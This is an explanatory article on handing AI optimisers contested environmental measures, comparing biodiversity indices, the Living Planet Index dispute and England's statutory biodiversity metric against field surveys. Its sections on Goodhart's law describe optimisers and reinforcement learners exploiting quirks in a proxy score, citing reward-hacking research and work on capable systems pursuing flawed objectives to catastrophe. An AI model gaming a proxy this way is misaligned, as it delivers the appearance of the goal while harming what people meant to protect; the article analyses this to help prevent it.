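# Giving an AI a disputed environmental measure to optimise

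## What an AI does with an environmental measure

Suppose a land company has several plans for an estate. One puts houses along the road, another converts the pasture to crops, and another plants woodland and earns less. The company asks an AI system to pick the plan that earns the most without harming nature. Profit is already a number, but someone has to supply a number for harm to nature before any software can compare the plans. From then on, the software works with that number.

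Requests like this are no longer unusual. Surveyors use AI tools to help choose sites, change designs and support planning applications, according to Pollock's *Environmental Management*, a page from RICS, the surveyors' professional body. Sustainability in the Digital Age's *AI-driven study maps Canada's best opportunities for conservation and restoration* (2026) describes an AI that ranked land across the country by its value for threatened species, ecological integrity, carbon storage and surface water. According to the same article, the ranking does not fully account for the cost of converting land or for local economic trade-offs, which a land company would care about most.

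### Plans, objective, constraints and search

An optimiser is software that searches a set of possible plans for the one with the best score. Conservation planners have used such software for decades. The *package overview* for prioritizr, one such program, describes the parts of a planning problem. The planner divides the area into units, often square or hexagonal cells, that people could manage separately. Each unit has a yes-or-no variable for whether the plan protects it. The objective is the quantity that the software makes as large as possible (to minimise cost, it maximises the saving). A constraint is a rule that a plan must obey to be considered, such as a budget ceiling or a minimum amount of habitat for each species.

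The next step is to search for the best plan. One of the program's practice datasets has only 90 units, but 90 yes-or-no choices allow more than a billion billion billion plans, too many to check one by one. Exact methods, like those prioritizr uses, will find the best plan given enough time, or a plan within a stated distance of the best. Older rule-of-thumb methods are simpler, but they don't show how close their plan is to the best one.

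Reinforcement learning suits problems where a plan unfolds over many steps. It trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward, which serves as the objective. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained this way to choose land for restoration. The simulated region has 128 by 128 cells, each with its own species, level of disturbance and restoration cost. A neural network ranks the cells, the program restores the top-ranked ones, and the simulated plant populations grow and spread. The program then calculates the reward as a weighted sum of carbon, biodiversity and cost. To improve the network, the program changes its settings at random, runs many simulations in parallel, and moves the settings towards the versions that earned higher rewards. Training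 uses no other measure of success, so if the biodiversity part of the reward is wrong, nothing else in the procedure will correct it.

### Nature as a weight or as a limit

There are two common ways to turn the company's request into an optimisation problem:

- Weight: maximise profit − *w* × harm.
- Limit: maximise profit, subject to harm ≤ *L*.

If harm is given a weight, *w* sets how much profit offsets one unit of harm, so the optimiser can accept any amount of harm if the plan is profitable enough. A limit rules out harm beyond *L*, whatever the profit. But it doesn't penalise harm below *L*, so where causing harm increases profit, the optimiser will tend to use the whole allowance.

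A system can combine hard rules with weighted penalties and bonuses. *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin* (Yao, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to a 25-kilometre square on the lake's western shore. A hard rule forbids new crops or buildings in cells beside the water. Existing crops and buildings there are allowed but carry a weighted penalty, while trees near the water earn a bonus, so replacing those crops and buildings with trees improves the system's score.

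Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a requirement nobody is willing to trade away should be set as a limit rather than given a weight. Their examples come from training neural networks, but the reasoning also applies to environmental measures. A weight sets the rate at which one goal is traded for another but does not determine the level that results. In one of their cases, finding a weight that removed half of a network's parameters took seven full training runs. A weight is also easy to relax quietly, because lowering it looks like routine tuning, whereas outsiders can check and contest a stated limit.

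They also show that for some problems no weight gives the answer that the limit gives. A company might have to choose between a profitable but destructive plan, a harmless plan that earns little, and a compromise. If the compromise earns less than a straight line between the two extremes would predict, a low weight selects the destructive plan and a high weight selects the harmless one. No weight selects the compromise, but a limit can. This can easily happen in decisions about whole fields, which a company either develops or doesn't.

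Ramirez and colleagues accept that weights may be the better choice when the quantity really is one preference among several. Limits can also be impossible to meet. For example, a literal reading of "without harming nature" would probably rule out every plan that includes a house. Using either a weight or a limit also means accepting the harm number as given.

### What the number stands for

Ecologists cannot measure biodiversity directly in its entirety, as Nobles (2025), in *The ethical foundations of biodiversity metrics*, points out, so they rely on substitutes. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of something that nobody can measure directly. Its validity is how well it tracks the thing it is meant to stand for. The proxies that a land company is likely to meet fall into three families:

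- A biodiversity index is a formula that turns data on species or ecosystems into one number.
- A habitat score is a number calculated from the area, type and condition of habitat, without counting animals.
- A money value puts a price on ecosystem services, the benefits people get from ecosystems, such as clean water, pollination and flood control.

*Global Metrics for Terrestrial Biodiversity* (Burgess, Ali and Bedford, 2024) draws on a database of 573 metrics, indicators, indices and map layers, and notes that users often cannot tell how they differ or what each is good for. The most common is species richness, the number of species in an area, according to *Beyond Species Richness for Biological Conservation* (2025). Companies get little help in choosing a metric. Sanchez-Ortiz, Stimpson and colleagues reviewed eight frameworks and tools in *Overcoming limitations in selection guidelines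 for state-of-nature metrics in corporate assessments*, and found too little evidence on how well the individual metrics perform. They warn that a company may use the confusion to pick whichever metric shows a favourable trend.

People who dispute one of these measures may disagree about the data, about whether the measure is valid, or about which aspect of nature matters. It is worth finding out which before paying for another survey.

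People may dispute the data behind a measure. For example, a local naturalist may object that a survey of the species in a wetland missed several. A second survey using better methods can settle the matter. One such method collects traces of DNA that organisms leave behind, and Nobles notes that it can reveal species that scientists may not yet have described.

More data may settle a dispute about a measure's validity if people agree on what it should track, but if they don't, the dispute can persist even when the data are perfect. Conservationists, for example, have often treated species richness as a sign that an ecosystem functions well. Early experiments found more plant growth where there were more species, but as Nobles recounts, they covered a handful of species at one level of the food chain, over small areas and short periods, and did not establish cause. Larger experiments could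 show whether richness and plant growth go together. It is harder to show whether richness tracks good functioning, because "good" depends partly on what people want, and they want fast growth in a forest but not in an algal bloom.

No amount of data can settle which aspect of nature matters. Newman and Peres-Neto, in *From metrics to meaning*, imagine a biologist who must recommend which of two sites to open to development. Site A has more species, but a few of them dominate. Site B has fewer species in more even numbers. An index that counts every species equally ranks A higher, and an index that gives more weight to common species ranks B higher. Even with an error-free count of every individual at both sites, the two indices would still rank the sites differently. Choosing between the indices is a judgement about what is worth keeping, and Newman and Peres-Neto hold that it is "not a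 scientific decision".

Some philosophers conclude from this disagreement that biodiversity is not a useful scientific concept. *Biodiversity Skepticism and Measurement Practices* rejects that inference because science often has several partial measures of one complicated thing, each adequate for a particular purpose. This is a fair reply for ecologists, who can consider several measures without combining them. But an optimiser with a single objective needs one ranking of the plans, so whoever writes the objective takes a position on what matters in nature, perhaps without noticing.

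### Goodhart's law and the strength of the search

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once people make it a target. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives the example of a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so bases part of the grade on the number of questions asked. Students then ask more questions, but they may learn no more than before, or even less, because the questions were not what caused the learning.

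Conservation has the same problem. The Red List Index tracks the extinction risk of groups of species. Newton (2011), in *Implications of Goodhart's Law for monitoring global biodiversity loss*, warned that making the index a policy target could change where conservation effort goes and how assessors carry out the assessments behind it. An optimiser without access to the underlying data cannot tamper with an assessment, but it can still direct all the effort at whatever improves the index, and do so more thoroughly than a committee would.

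That thoroughness is why the strength of the search matters. A plan can score well because it is good for nature or because the measure errs in its favour. Among a few ordinary plans, the second case may never come up. A search through millions of plans will probably turn up some of these errors, and it keeps whatever scores highest. (Even purely random error flatters the winner.)

A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes this concrete. It concerns the possible outputs of a text generator, but the arithmetic is the same for land plans. There are three types:

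- Good plans make up 49% of those available, with a true quality of 0.9 and a proxy score of 0.62.
- Mediocre plans make up another 49%, with a true quality of 0.6 and a proxy score of 0.48.
- Odd plans make up the remaining 2%. Their true quality is only 0.4, but a quirk of the measure gives them the top proxy score, 0.64.

Now let a search draw plans at random and keep the one with the highest proxy score:

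| Plans examined | Chance of choosing an odd plan | Average true quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.84 |
| 50 | 64% | 0.58 |
| 200 | 98% | 0.41 |

Every row uses the same measure. A little searching helps because the measure separates good plans from mediocre ones, but further searching mostly finds plans that exploit its quirk. Someone who had tested the measure on a handful of typical plans would have found it quite reliable.

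*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) stresses that when a proxy leaves out something that matters, optimisation can sacrifice a great deal of it for a tiny gain in the score. For example, if a habitat score has no term for artificial light, keeping street lamps away from bats does not raise the score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that strong optimisation pushes a system towards options that were rare in the data behind the measure, such as an estate plan unlike any existing landscape. The measure is least reliable for such options.

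The worry here is that the software is too capable, whereas people usually worry that it isn't capable enough. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions a very capable system pursuing a flawed fixed objective does catastrophic damage, whereas random or simple behaviour is safe. They have in mind systems far more powerful than an estate planner, and their conditions may not hold on a farm. More encouragingly, they also show that limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results, much like stopping at five plans in the table.

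In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often the decline happens in small artificial worlds where they knew the true objective. They generated proxies at varying distances from it and increased the optimisation step by step, which gave 30,400 data points. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true result ended below a level it had reached earlier. That share depends on the worlds and proxies they chose, so it doesn't give the odds for an actual estate. It does suggest that the problem is common but not inevitable, and that a flawed measure can still be worth using.

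This also affects how to test a measure. A good correlation between a habitat score and wildlife across ordinary countryside is some evidence for the score, but it does not establish that the highest-scoring plan is the best for wildlife. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that a proxy needs to be validated under the selection it will guide. For the land company, that means checking the measure on the kind of plan the optimiser picks.

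## Choosing a biodiversity index

The land company has to pick a measure before it can check it on the optimiser's plans. It has many indices to choose from, and two that look alike can favour opposite plans. Some indices describe a single site, some compare a site with an undisturbed one, and some track species across the world.

### Species richness and diversity indices

Species richness ignores how many individuals each species has. Diversity indices take this into account by using each species' share of all the individuals, *p*. Two are common:

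- The Shannon index is −Σ *p* ln *p*, added up over the species.
- The Simpson index is Σ *p*², the chance that two individuals picked at random belong to the same species. Ecologists often use its inverse, 1/Σ *p*², so that a higher number means more diversity.

Hill numbers put all three on one scale:

D = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The result is a number of "effective species". A site scores 4 if it is as diverse as a site with four equally common species. The setting *q* controls how much weight common species get. At *q* = 0 the formula gives species richness, at *q* = 2 it gives the inverse Simpson index, and as *q* approaches 1 it approaches the exponential of the Shannon index.

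Suppose site 1 has ten species, one with 91% of the individuals and nine with 1% each. Site 2 has four species in equal numbers.

| Index | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Richness (*q* = 0) | 10 | 4 |
| Exponential of Shannon (*q* = 1) | 1.65 | 4 |
| Inverse Simpson (*q* = 2) | 1.21 | 4 |

Site 1 is well ahead on richness but well behind on the other two indices. The ranking reverses at about *q* = 0.43, and no fact about either site determines which value of *q* is right.

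Giving more weight to common species makes an index less sensitive to the loss of scarce ones. If all nine scarce species disappeared from site 1, richness would fall from 10 to 1, but inverse Simpson would fall only from 1.21 to 1. An optimiser could also raise inverse Simpson by destroying wildlife. If site 1 has 100 individuals and a plan removes 90 of the 91 that belong to the dominant species, ten equally common species remain and the score rises from 1.21 to 10.

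None of these numbers depends on which species are present. Replacing the four species at site 2 with four invasive ones would leave its column unchanged.

### The case against species richness

Fletcher and colleagues, in *Beyond Species Richness for Biological Conservation*, urge conservationists to treat richness as no more than "the barest of starting points". They argue in part that measured richness depends heavily on how long surveyors look and how large an area they search. Richness also rises when one individual of a new species arrives, but falls only when a species loses its last individual, so it can hold steady or rise while most species are declining.

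A biodiversity index can also mislead when a project is meant to help particular species. Fletcher and colleagues reanalysed 33 years of bird surveys from an abandoned farm in north-east England, where the aim was to let woodland return. Woodland bird species and individuals both increased, as intended. But total richness fell because farmland birds left, and Shannon diversity also fell, so both measures made the project look like a failure.

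A third example, from south-western Ghana, is closer to the land company's problem. Producing the region's food with low-yield farming would leave almost half the bird species with less than half the population they would have without farming. High-yield farming on less land, with the rest left as native vegetation, would leave no species below that level. Many of the birds do badly under any farming, so they need uncleared land. An optimiser that scored each field separately by species richness would miss this and favour low-yield farming, because survey plots with low-yield farming had more bird species than plots with high-yield farming.

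Richness still has advantages. It is easy to explain, and it needs only a list of species, while most alternatives need counts of individuals. It also reflects the loss of scarce species, which inverse Simpson barely does. In the English example, counting only woodland species gave the right answer, so a better choice of species may be enough to fix the problem. Fletcher and colleagues prefer to report the abundance of individual species, but they accept that this often takes more monitoring and money.

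### Comparing a site with an undisturbed one

Mean species abundance (MSA) and the Biodiversity Intactness Index (BII) compare a site that people have altered with a control, which may be the same site at an earlier date or an undisturbed site elsewhere. Companies use both indices to report their effects on nature. In *Comparing mean species abundance and the biodiversity intactness index*, Stimpson, Bull and Milner-Gulland tested whether the two are interchangeable.

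To calculate MSA, researchers divide the abundance of each control-site species at the altered site by its abundance at the control site. They cap each ratio at 1, then average the ratios. Every original species counts equally, a gain above the control level in one cannot make up for a loss in another, and new arrivals are not counted.

BII multiplies a score for how similar the two sites are in their mix of species by the ratio of their total abundances. Common species dominate it, and it has no upper limit.

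Suppose a control site has three species with 90, 5 and 5 individuals. After a development, the common species still has 90 and the other two are gone. MSA is (1 + 0 + 0)/3, or 0.33. BII is 0.90, because 90 of the 100 individuals remain and the similarity score does not fall when the only change is that species decline.

Field data contain more extreme cases. At one site in the Brazilian savanna, the native ants had almost vanished but a single new species was abundant. MSA there was 0.007 and BII was 0.69. At a site in another study, large numbers of newly arrived ground beetles pushed BII to 231, while MSA was 0.5.

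Across about 1,200 real pairs of sites, MSA and BII ranked sites in a broadly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1. Stimpson and colleagues conclude that either index can guide investors, but that nobody should compare one company's MSA with another's BII. They favour MSA when a company is held responsible for damage to an intact ecosystem and rare species matter. A version of BII that counts only the original species and stops at 1 suits cases where the concern is ecosystem services, because common species supply most of them. The uncapped version suits a company that gets credit for managing a changing ecosystem well, but it is a risky objective for an optimiser. If no original species survives, the similarity score and BII are both zero, but if even a few original individuals remain, one extremely abundant new species can offset the loss of nearly all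 the rest.

Commercial BII tools usually estimate the index from a database of field studies. A company's score may therefore reflect how similar land has fared elsewhere, and a rare plant growing on its own land may not affect the score.

### Measures of extinction risk

The Red List Index and STAR (Species Threat Abatement and Restoration) are both based on the Red List, in which the International Union for Conservation of Nature sorts species by extinction risk.

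The Red List Index gives each species a weight: 0 for Least Concern, 1 for Near Threatened, 2 for Vulnerable, 3 for Endangered, 4 for Critically Endangered and 5 for Extinct. It adds up the weights, divides by the total if every species were extinct, and subtracts the result from 1. If one species out of ten moves from Least Concern to Critically Endangered, the index falls by 4/50, or 0.08. If a common bird's population falls by a tenth but its category stays the same, the index does not change. The management of a single estate will hardly ever change a species' global category, so the index is little help to the company in choosing between plans.

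STAR works for individual places. For each threatened or near-threatened species, it multiplies three things: the percentage of the species' remaining habitat that lies in the place, a weight from 1 for Near Threatened to 4 for Critically Endangered, and the share of the species' extinction risk that comes from a given threat. If an estate holds 10% of the habitat of a Critically Endangered frog, and crop farming causes half of the frog's risk, the frog adds 10 × 4 × 0.5 = 20 to the estate's score for crop farming. The score measures how much the company could reduce extinction risk by removing that threat. Species of Least Concern have a weight of zero, so an estate with no threatened or near-threatened species scores zero under every plan, including one that paves the whole site.

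### What the Living Planet Index averages

The Living Planet Index, which the conservation organisation WWF publishes with the Zoological Society of London, is the best-known biodiversity index. It tracks the average change in the size of monitored populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians. According to WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026), these populations declined by an average of 73% between 1970 and 2022.

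*A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* (Ritchie, 2026) explains that the figure is an average across populations, although many people take it to mean that 73% of the world's wild animals have gone or that 73% of species are declining. Of the 35,803 populations in the new edition, 50% declined, 43% increased and 7% were stable. Successive editions also do not form a single trend. The reported decline rose from 69% in the 2022 edition to 73% in the 2024 edition mostly because new data shifted the whole trend line, going back to 1970.

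The calculation starts with the ratio of each population's size to its size the year before. It averages the logarithms of these ratios across the populations of a species, then across species, animal groups, regions, and finally land, fresh water and sea. The index starts at 1 in 1970, and each later year's value is the previous year's value multiplied by the resulting average ratio.

Averaging logarithms amounts to taking a geometric mean, in which a tenfold fall cancels a tenfold rise. Suppose one population falls from 1,000 to 100 while another grows from 10 to 100. The ratios are 0.1 and 10, so their geometric mean is 1. The index does not change, even though the total number of animals falls from 1,010 to 200, a loss of 80%.

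The reverse can also happen. Our World in Data's *Living Planet Index* (2022) gives the example of ten populations, where nine are stable and one falls by 99%. The geometric mean shows a 37% decline, whereas an ordinary average of the changes shows a decline of about 10%.

Puurtinen, Elo and Kotiaho (2022), in *The Living Planet Index does not measure abundance*, object that readers mistake the index for a measure of abundance. Defenders reply that it is meant to measure proportional change. *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool* describes the index as an early warning, because populations shrink before species die out. Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different goals. If a company used this kind of average as its objective, raising a pond's newts from 5 to 10 would count as much as raising a hillside's skylarks from 500 to 1,000. An optimiser would therefore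 look for small populations like the newts, which take fewer additional animals to double.

### The dispute over the Living Planet Index

Some researchers accept proportional change as the goal but still think the index exaggerates the decline. An early criticism was that the index fills in missing years by fitting a smooth curve through the data for each well-sampled population, and random fluctuations can shift the ends of that curve. *Accounting for random population fluctuations in the Living Planet Index* reports that this exaggerated the decline by 9.6% but does not invalidate the index.

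Buschke and colleagues also simulated populations that rose or fell at random by equal numbers of animals. Average abundance stayed level, but the index fell. In *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024) think the index was right here, because the simulated populations drift apart, many become rare, and all of them would eventually die out. The index stays flat when populations vary around a steady level.

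Toszogyova and colleagues found other problems, and most of them push the index down:

- Zeros. A ratio cannot include a zero, so the method adds 1% of a population's average size to every count in a series that contains one. A population that drops to zero then appears to shrink enormously, by an amount that depends on the arbitrary 1%. Zeros are more common at the end of a series than at the beginning, because people seldom start counting animals that are not there. Without zeros, the final index rose from 33% of its 1970 level to 52%.
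- Sparse records. Suppose a stable population has three animals. One pair of surveys records 3 and then 5, and another records 3 and then 1. The errors are the same size, but the ratios are 5/3 and 1/3, and their geometric mean shows a 25% decline. Many populations in the database have only two records.
- Early data. Every later value builds on the earlier ones, and there are few records from the 1970s. Four counts of one declining viper population, from 1974 to 1977, turned a 72% rise for land vertebrates in Europe and northern Asia into a 17% fall.
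- Weighting. The index gives more weight to regions and groups with more species, so a few tropical populations can drive the result. McRae, Deinet and Freeman (2017), in *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index*, introduced the weights to correct for the surplus of data from well-studied places. They changed a 20% decline between 1970 and 2012 into a 58% decline.

After the critics removed the weights and made the other corrections, they could not distinguish the result from no average decline, according to their summary, *The Living Planet Index is not a reliable measure of population changes*. They do not conclude that wildlife is fine. Nobody was counting animals in many of the places that people have since turned into farms and towns.

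McRae, Marconi and colleagues, who produce the index, point out in their reply, *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation*, that they had dropped the viper population in 2020. They also say the critics switched off a setting that limits any one-year change to a factor of ten, which made the corrections look larger. The decline doesn't depend on the sparse data from the 1970s, since the index falls by 2.5% to 2.8% a year whether it starts in 1970, 1980, 1990 or 2000.

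McRae and colleagues object mainly that the critics replace one bias with another. Removing zeros and sparse records discards 79% of the land populations from Central and South America but only 18% of those from Europe and northern Asia. The remaining populations come mostly from places where recent declines have been milder. They also want to keep zeros because some record real local extinctions, which an index of decline ought to include.

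The critics, Storch, Smyčka and Toszogyova, had already answered an earlier version of this reply in *Reply to: Maximising time-series inclusion*. They accept that keeping sparse records is "probably a matter of taste", but they argue that an average of ratios cannot handle a zero, even when the extinction is real, so researchers should analyse extinctions separately. They add that the team's choices on sparse data, weights and zeros all make the decline look steeper, which would suit an index meant only to raise the alarm. But they concede that they cannot show that the true decline is smaller.

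Later work supports the critics on zeros. In *Assessing the sensitivity and robustness of the Living Planet Index*, Cruz-Rodríguez, Mével and colleagues (2026), including McRae and two others from the index team, simulated stable populations, for which the index should stay at 1. Deleting data wherever the real database has gaps made little difference, but inserting zeros wherever the real database has them produced a decline. The published decline may still be real, because some zeros may mark actual extinctions, which the simulation didn't include. Whether it is real depends heavily on how many of the zeros are genuine, and the original sources often don't contain enough information to tell.

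The index team's own tests confirm that sparse data affect the result. The Living Planet Index's *LPR2024 Technical Supplement* (2024) reports that leaving out populations with records spanning less than ten years changed the final figure by only 4 percentage points, but leaving out those with few data points had a stronger effect. Our World in Data reports that excluding populations with less than ten years of data from the 2026 edition reduces the average decline from 73% to 40%.

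The evidence supports a substantial decline in many monitored populations, but not a precise global average. Given this dispute, a company that builds its own index from repeated surveys should decide how to treat zeros and missing years before the optimiser runs, then recalculate the results under the alternative treatments. Otherwise the ranking of plans may depend on a 1% adjustment without anyone noticing.

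### Value judgements inside an index

Choosing a biodiversity index involves judgements about what matters, and so does each index's formula. The Red List Index counts a species' move from Least Concern to Near Threatened as being as bad as its move from Critically Endangered to Extinct. MSA gives a rare beetle the same weight as the most common grass, whereas BII gives more weight to more abundant species. The Living Planet Index treats the halving of a tiny population and of a huge one as equal losses.

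The choice of control site is another such judgement. An estate may have been forest a thousand years ago, hay meadow in 1900 and heavily grazed pasture last year. Planting trees on it counts as restoration if the control site is forest, but as habitat destruction if it is hay meadow. Stimpson and colleagues note that critics call the idea of an intact state essentially subjective, while others defend it as useful for policy.

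This fits Nobles's point that what counts as a good ecosystem depends partly on what people want, but it does not make every index equally good. Once a company has said that it wants to prevent extinctions, ecologists can show with data why total richness is a poor choice. Storch and colleagues similarly say that a subjective decision need not be wrong. Problems arise when nobody states the judgement behind the index. A committee may notice that its index has produced an absurd result and overrule it, whereas an optimiser applies the same weights to every plan.

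### Questions to ask before adopting an index

- What is the index supposed to protect? United Nations accounting guidance proposes the number of tree and bird species as a sign of a forest's condition. If the real concern is pollination, Fletcher and colleagues would count the species that do the pollinating.
- Can the company's choices change it? The Red List Index and the global Living Planet Index will be the same whatever happens on one estate.
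- What is the cheapest way to raise it? An ecologist should try to find a bad plan with a high score before the optimiser does.
- What is the baseline, and who chose it?
- Does the number come from surveys of this land, or from a model of similar land?
- Would another index change the ranking?

*Making money talk nicely* (Hickman, Cantele and colleagues, 2026) applied eight biodiversity assessment tools to 500 large American companies and found only low to moderate correlation between the rankings. An investor could reach quite different conclusions about the same company by switching tools. Besides using different indices, the tools vary in how much of a company's supply chain they include and how they model pressures such as water use, and some do not document their methods. That may be why they disagree more than MSA and BII do when calculated from the same field data.

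Changing the method can also change what a company decides to do. *Alternative life cycle impact assessment methods for biodiversity footprinting* compares two ways of calculating the footprint of a Dutch dairy multinational. One attributed the largest impacts to land-use change abroad for imported animal feed, while the other highlighted water use in growing the feed and greenhouse gas emissions on the farms. A manager given the first result would look for new feed suppliers, but might start by cutting emissions on the farms if given the second.

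The land company can test its choice of index with fairly little work. It can run the search once under each of two or three indices that reflect different values, then score all the leading plans under every index. Rescoring the winners from one search isn't enough, because the best plan under another index may not be among them. If the same plans rank highest each time, the choice of index matters little for this decision. If the order reverses, as it did for the two sites with ten and four species, someone with the authority to decide needs to say which parts of nature matter most on this estate.

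## Testing a habitat score against field surveys

In England, the law specifies a measure for the land company, the statutory biodiversity metric, which is the official formula for a site's habitat score. Since February 2024, the biodiversity net gain (BNG) rule has required most developments to raise this score by at least 10%, on their own land or elsewhere, and keep the gain for at least 30 years. Developments of up to 0.2 hectares have been exempt since August 2026, according to Bristol Tree Forum's *Small sites, big losses* (2026).

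Software can calculate this score for any plan almost instantly, which makes it tempting to use as an optimiser's objective. Other countries are copying it, with offshoots in Singapore, Sweden, India and elsewhere (Duffus, Atkins and colleagues, 2025, *A globally influential area-condition metric is a poor proxy for invertebrate biodiversity*). The original is also one of the few habitat scores that ecologists have compared with wildlife in the field.

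### How the score works

The metric gives each piece of habitat a number of biodiversity units:

units = size × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

- Size is the area in hectares.
- Distinctiveness is a fixed number for each type of habitat, which depends on its rarity, legal protection and importance for species. It is 2 for low, 4 for medium, 6 for high and 8 for very high.
- Condition is 1 for poor, 2 for moderate and 3 for good. An ecologist visits the site and works through a checklist to decide.
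- Strategic significance is 1, 1.10 or 1.15, depending on how well the habitat serves local priorities for nature recovery.

Suppose the estate has 2 hectares of neutral grassland, which has medium distinctiveness. It is in moderate condition and has low strategic significance, so it scores 2 × 4 × 2 × 1 = 16 units. The required 10% gain would bring it to 17.6 units. Improving its condition by one step, to good, would bring it to 2 × 4 × 3 × 1 = 24 units, a rise of 50%, or five times the required gain.

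Extra multipliers reduce the score of habitat that doesn't exist yet, to allow for the years it will take to develop, the difficulty of creating it and its distance from the loss. Suppose their product is 0.56. If the company builds on its grassland and promises new grassland in good condition, each new hectare counts for 4 × 3 × 0.56 = 6.72 units, so it needs about 2.6 hectares to reach 17.6 units (ignoring whatever the new site was worth before). If it promises only moderate condition, it needs about 3.9 hectares. An optimiser that can set the promised condition could reduce the land needed by about 1.3 hectares by changing "moderate" to "good" in the forecast, although the reduction would be smaller if good condition took longer to develop.

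A plan must also follow rules about which habitats can replace which. For example, woodland of medium distinctiveness can be replaced by other woodland of medium distinctiveness or by any habitat of high distinctiveness (Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery, 2026). Ancient woodland counts as irreplaceable and is excluded from the calculation. An optimiser needs these rules as constraints, because under the formula alone one hectare of the best habitat, at 24 units, equals 12 hectares of the worst.

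### What the field surveys found

In *England's statutory biodiversity metric enhances plant, but not bird nor butterfly, biodiversity*, Marshall, Wade and colleagues (2024) compared the score with long-term wildlife records from 24 sites. They scored the habitats per hectare and left out strategic significance, which gave values from 2 to 24. They then tested whether these scores were linked to the numbers of species, individuals and threatened species, and to how rare or declining the species were nationally.

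The plant data came from about 1,000 small plots at 23 sites. Habitats with higher scores had more plant species, and those species had smaller ranges and had declined more. The number of threatened plant species showed no link with the score. The effects were small, with each extra unit associated with only about 1% more plant species. Improving the company's grassland from moderate to good would add 4 units per hectare, a 50% rise in the score. If the same relationship held there, that rise would be associated with about 4% more plant species, and the required 10% gain with less than 1% more.

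The score agrees with the plant results partly because of how the government built it. Distinctiveness depends partly on how rare and how well protected a habitat is, and Marshall and colleagues point out that this information is closely related to data on plant ranges. They therefore expected to find plants with small ranges in high-scoring habitats. The agreement with plants is weaker evidence for the score than an equally close match with an unrelated group would be.

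The test used bird data from eight sites and butterfly data from 13. None of the five measures for either group showed a significant link with the habitat score.

Duffus and colleagues surveyed animals that move around less, so their numbers should reflect the field where they live. They studied 36 parcels of grassland and arable land in southern England, 14 in 2022 and 22 in 2023. In each parcel they sank plastic cups into the ground as pitfall traps to catch beetles, spiders, woodlice and other invertebrates. They counted the animals in both years. In 2022 they identified the ground beetles by eye, and in 2023 they used DNA to identify species across the whole catch.

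Neither the number of animals nor the number of species was reliably related to distinctiveness multiplied by condition. The number of animals in May 2023 came closest, with a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Some grasslands of low or medium distinctiveness had more species and individuals than grasslands of very high distinctiveness. The team found seven nationally scarce species, which were about as frequent in low-scoring parcels as in high-scoring ones.

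The condition checklist may explain some of the mismatch. A grassland loses marks if scattered scrub, bare ground or certain "undesirable" plants cover more than 5% of it. But scrub and bare ground shelter distinctive ground invertebrates, and the "undesirable" plants include thistles and nettles, which feed pollinators. Marshall and colleagues trace some of these criteria to an older farm scheme, and think they describe good grazing land better than good habitat. An optimiser that could choose how to manage the grassland would raise the score by clearing the scrub and thistles.

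The metric also gives no credit for farming in a way that helps wild plants, because it fixes the condition of all cropland at 1. Yet the only plots in Marshall and colleagues' data with more than one threatened plant species were in a wheat field that had received no herbicide since 1968.

### What a null result can show

These studies did not detect a relationship between the score and birds, butterflies or ground invertebrates, but one may still exist, because small studies often miss real relationships. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a relationship of a given strength if it exists.

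The table gives approximate figures for a simple study with one measurement per site and the usual 5% threshold. The middle column gives the weakest correlation the study would detect 80% of the time. The last column shows how often, at that correlation, the higher-scoring of two sites would have more wildlife.

| Sites | Weakest correlation it would usually detect | Higher-scoring site has more wildlife |
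|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.85 | 82% of the time |
| 13 | 0.71 | 75% |
| 22 | 0.57 | 69% |
| 85 | 0.30 | 60% |

Marshall and colleagues' analyses were more complex than this, but their bird data came from only eight sites. Five years of counts at each site don't help much, because each site had one score throughout, leaving only eight scores to compare. Their reported standard error implies that one extra unit could go with anything from about 7% fewer to 8% more bird species. That range includes both no effect and an effect several times larger than the one for plants.

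So their conclusion that a 10% gain will probably bring "negligible gains" for birds and butterflies goes further than their data allow. They acknowledge the low statistical power and say that more sites might reveal a real trend for birds. Any difference was also harder to see because most of their sites were protected nature reserves and none of the bird routes crossed land in poor condition overall.

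Duffus and colleagues also accept that their sample was too small to detect a weak relationship reliably, but they argue that planners apply the metric to one site at a time, so a useful score should distinguish between sites even in a small sample. This is a good argument in the land company's case, because the company has to choose between a few fields, and a weak tendency across thousands would not help it much.

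The field surveys' evidence about individual parcels is stronger than their null results. Parcels with the same habitat type and condition had very different invertebrate communities, and a few clear cases are enough to show that a low score doesn't guarantee poor wildlife. An optimiser will build on low-scoring land where it can, because it has fewer units to replace there. If some of that land is rich in invertebrates, the score gives the optimiser no reason to avoid it.

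The plant result has the opposite problem. With about 1,000 plots, Marshall and colleagues could detect a statistically significant relationship even if it was too weak to matter when choosing between two fields, so significance alone doesn't show that the score is good enough to optimise.

### When ecologists disagree about condition

The score also depends on which ecologist judges the habitat's condition. In *England’s statutory biodiversity metric offers lessons in ensuring metrics for nature markets*, Salamanca Leon, Hallman and colleagues gave an online test to 155 ecologists who carry out BNG assessments or are likely to. Each saw photographs and videos of four habitats, some in good condition and some in poor, and answered questions based on the official checklist.

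The ecologists generally recognised poor condition more often than good condition. They had an estimated 53% chance of rating a neutral grassland in good condition as good or moderate, and a 47% chance of rating it poor, which gives a third of the correct score. The chance of rating good condition as good or moderate was 74% for modified grassland, a more common type with low distinctiveness. Only 8% of respondents correctly answered "yes" to one item on the neutral grassland checklist. Neither training nor years of experience made a detectable difference.

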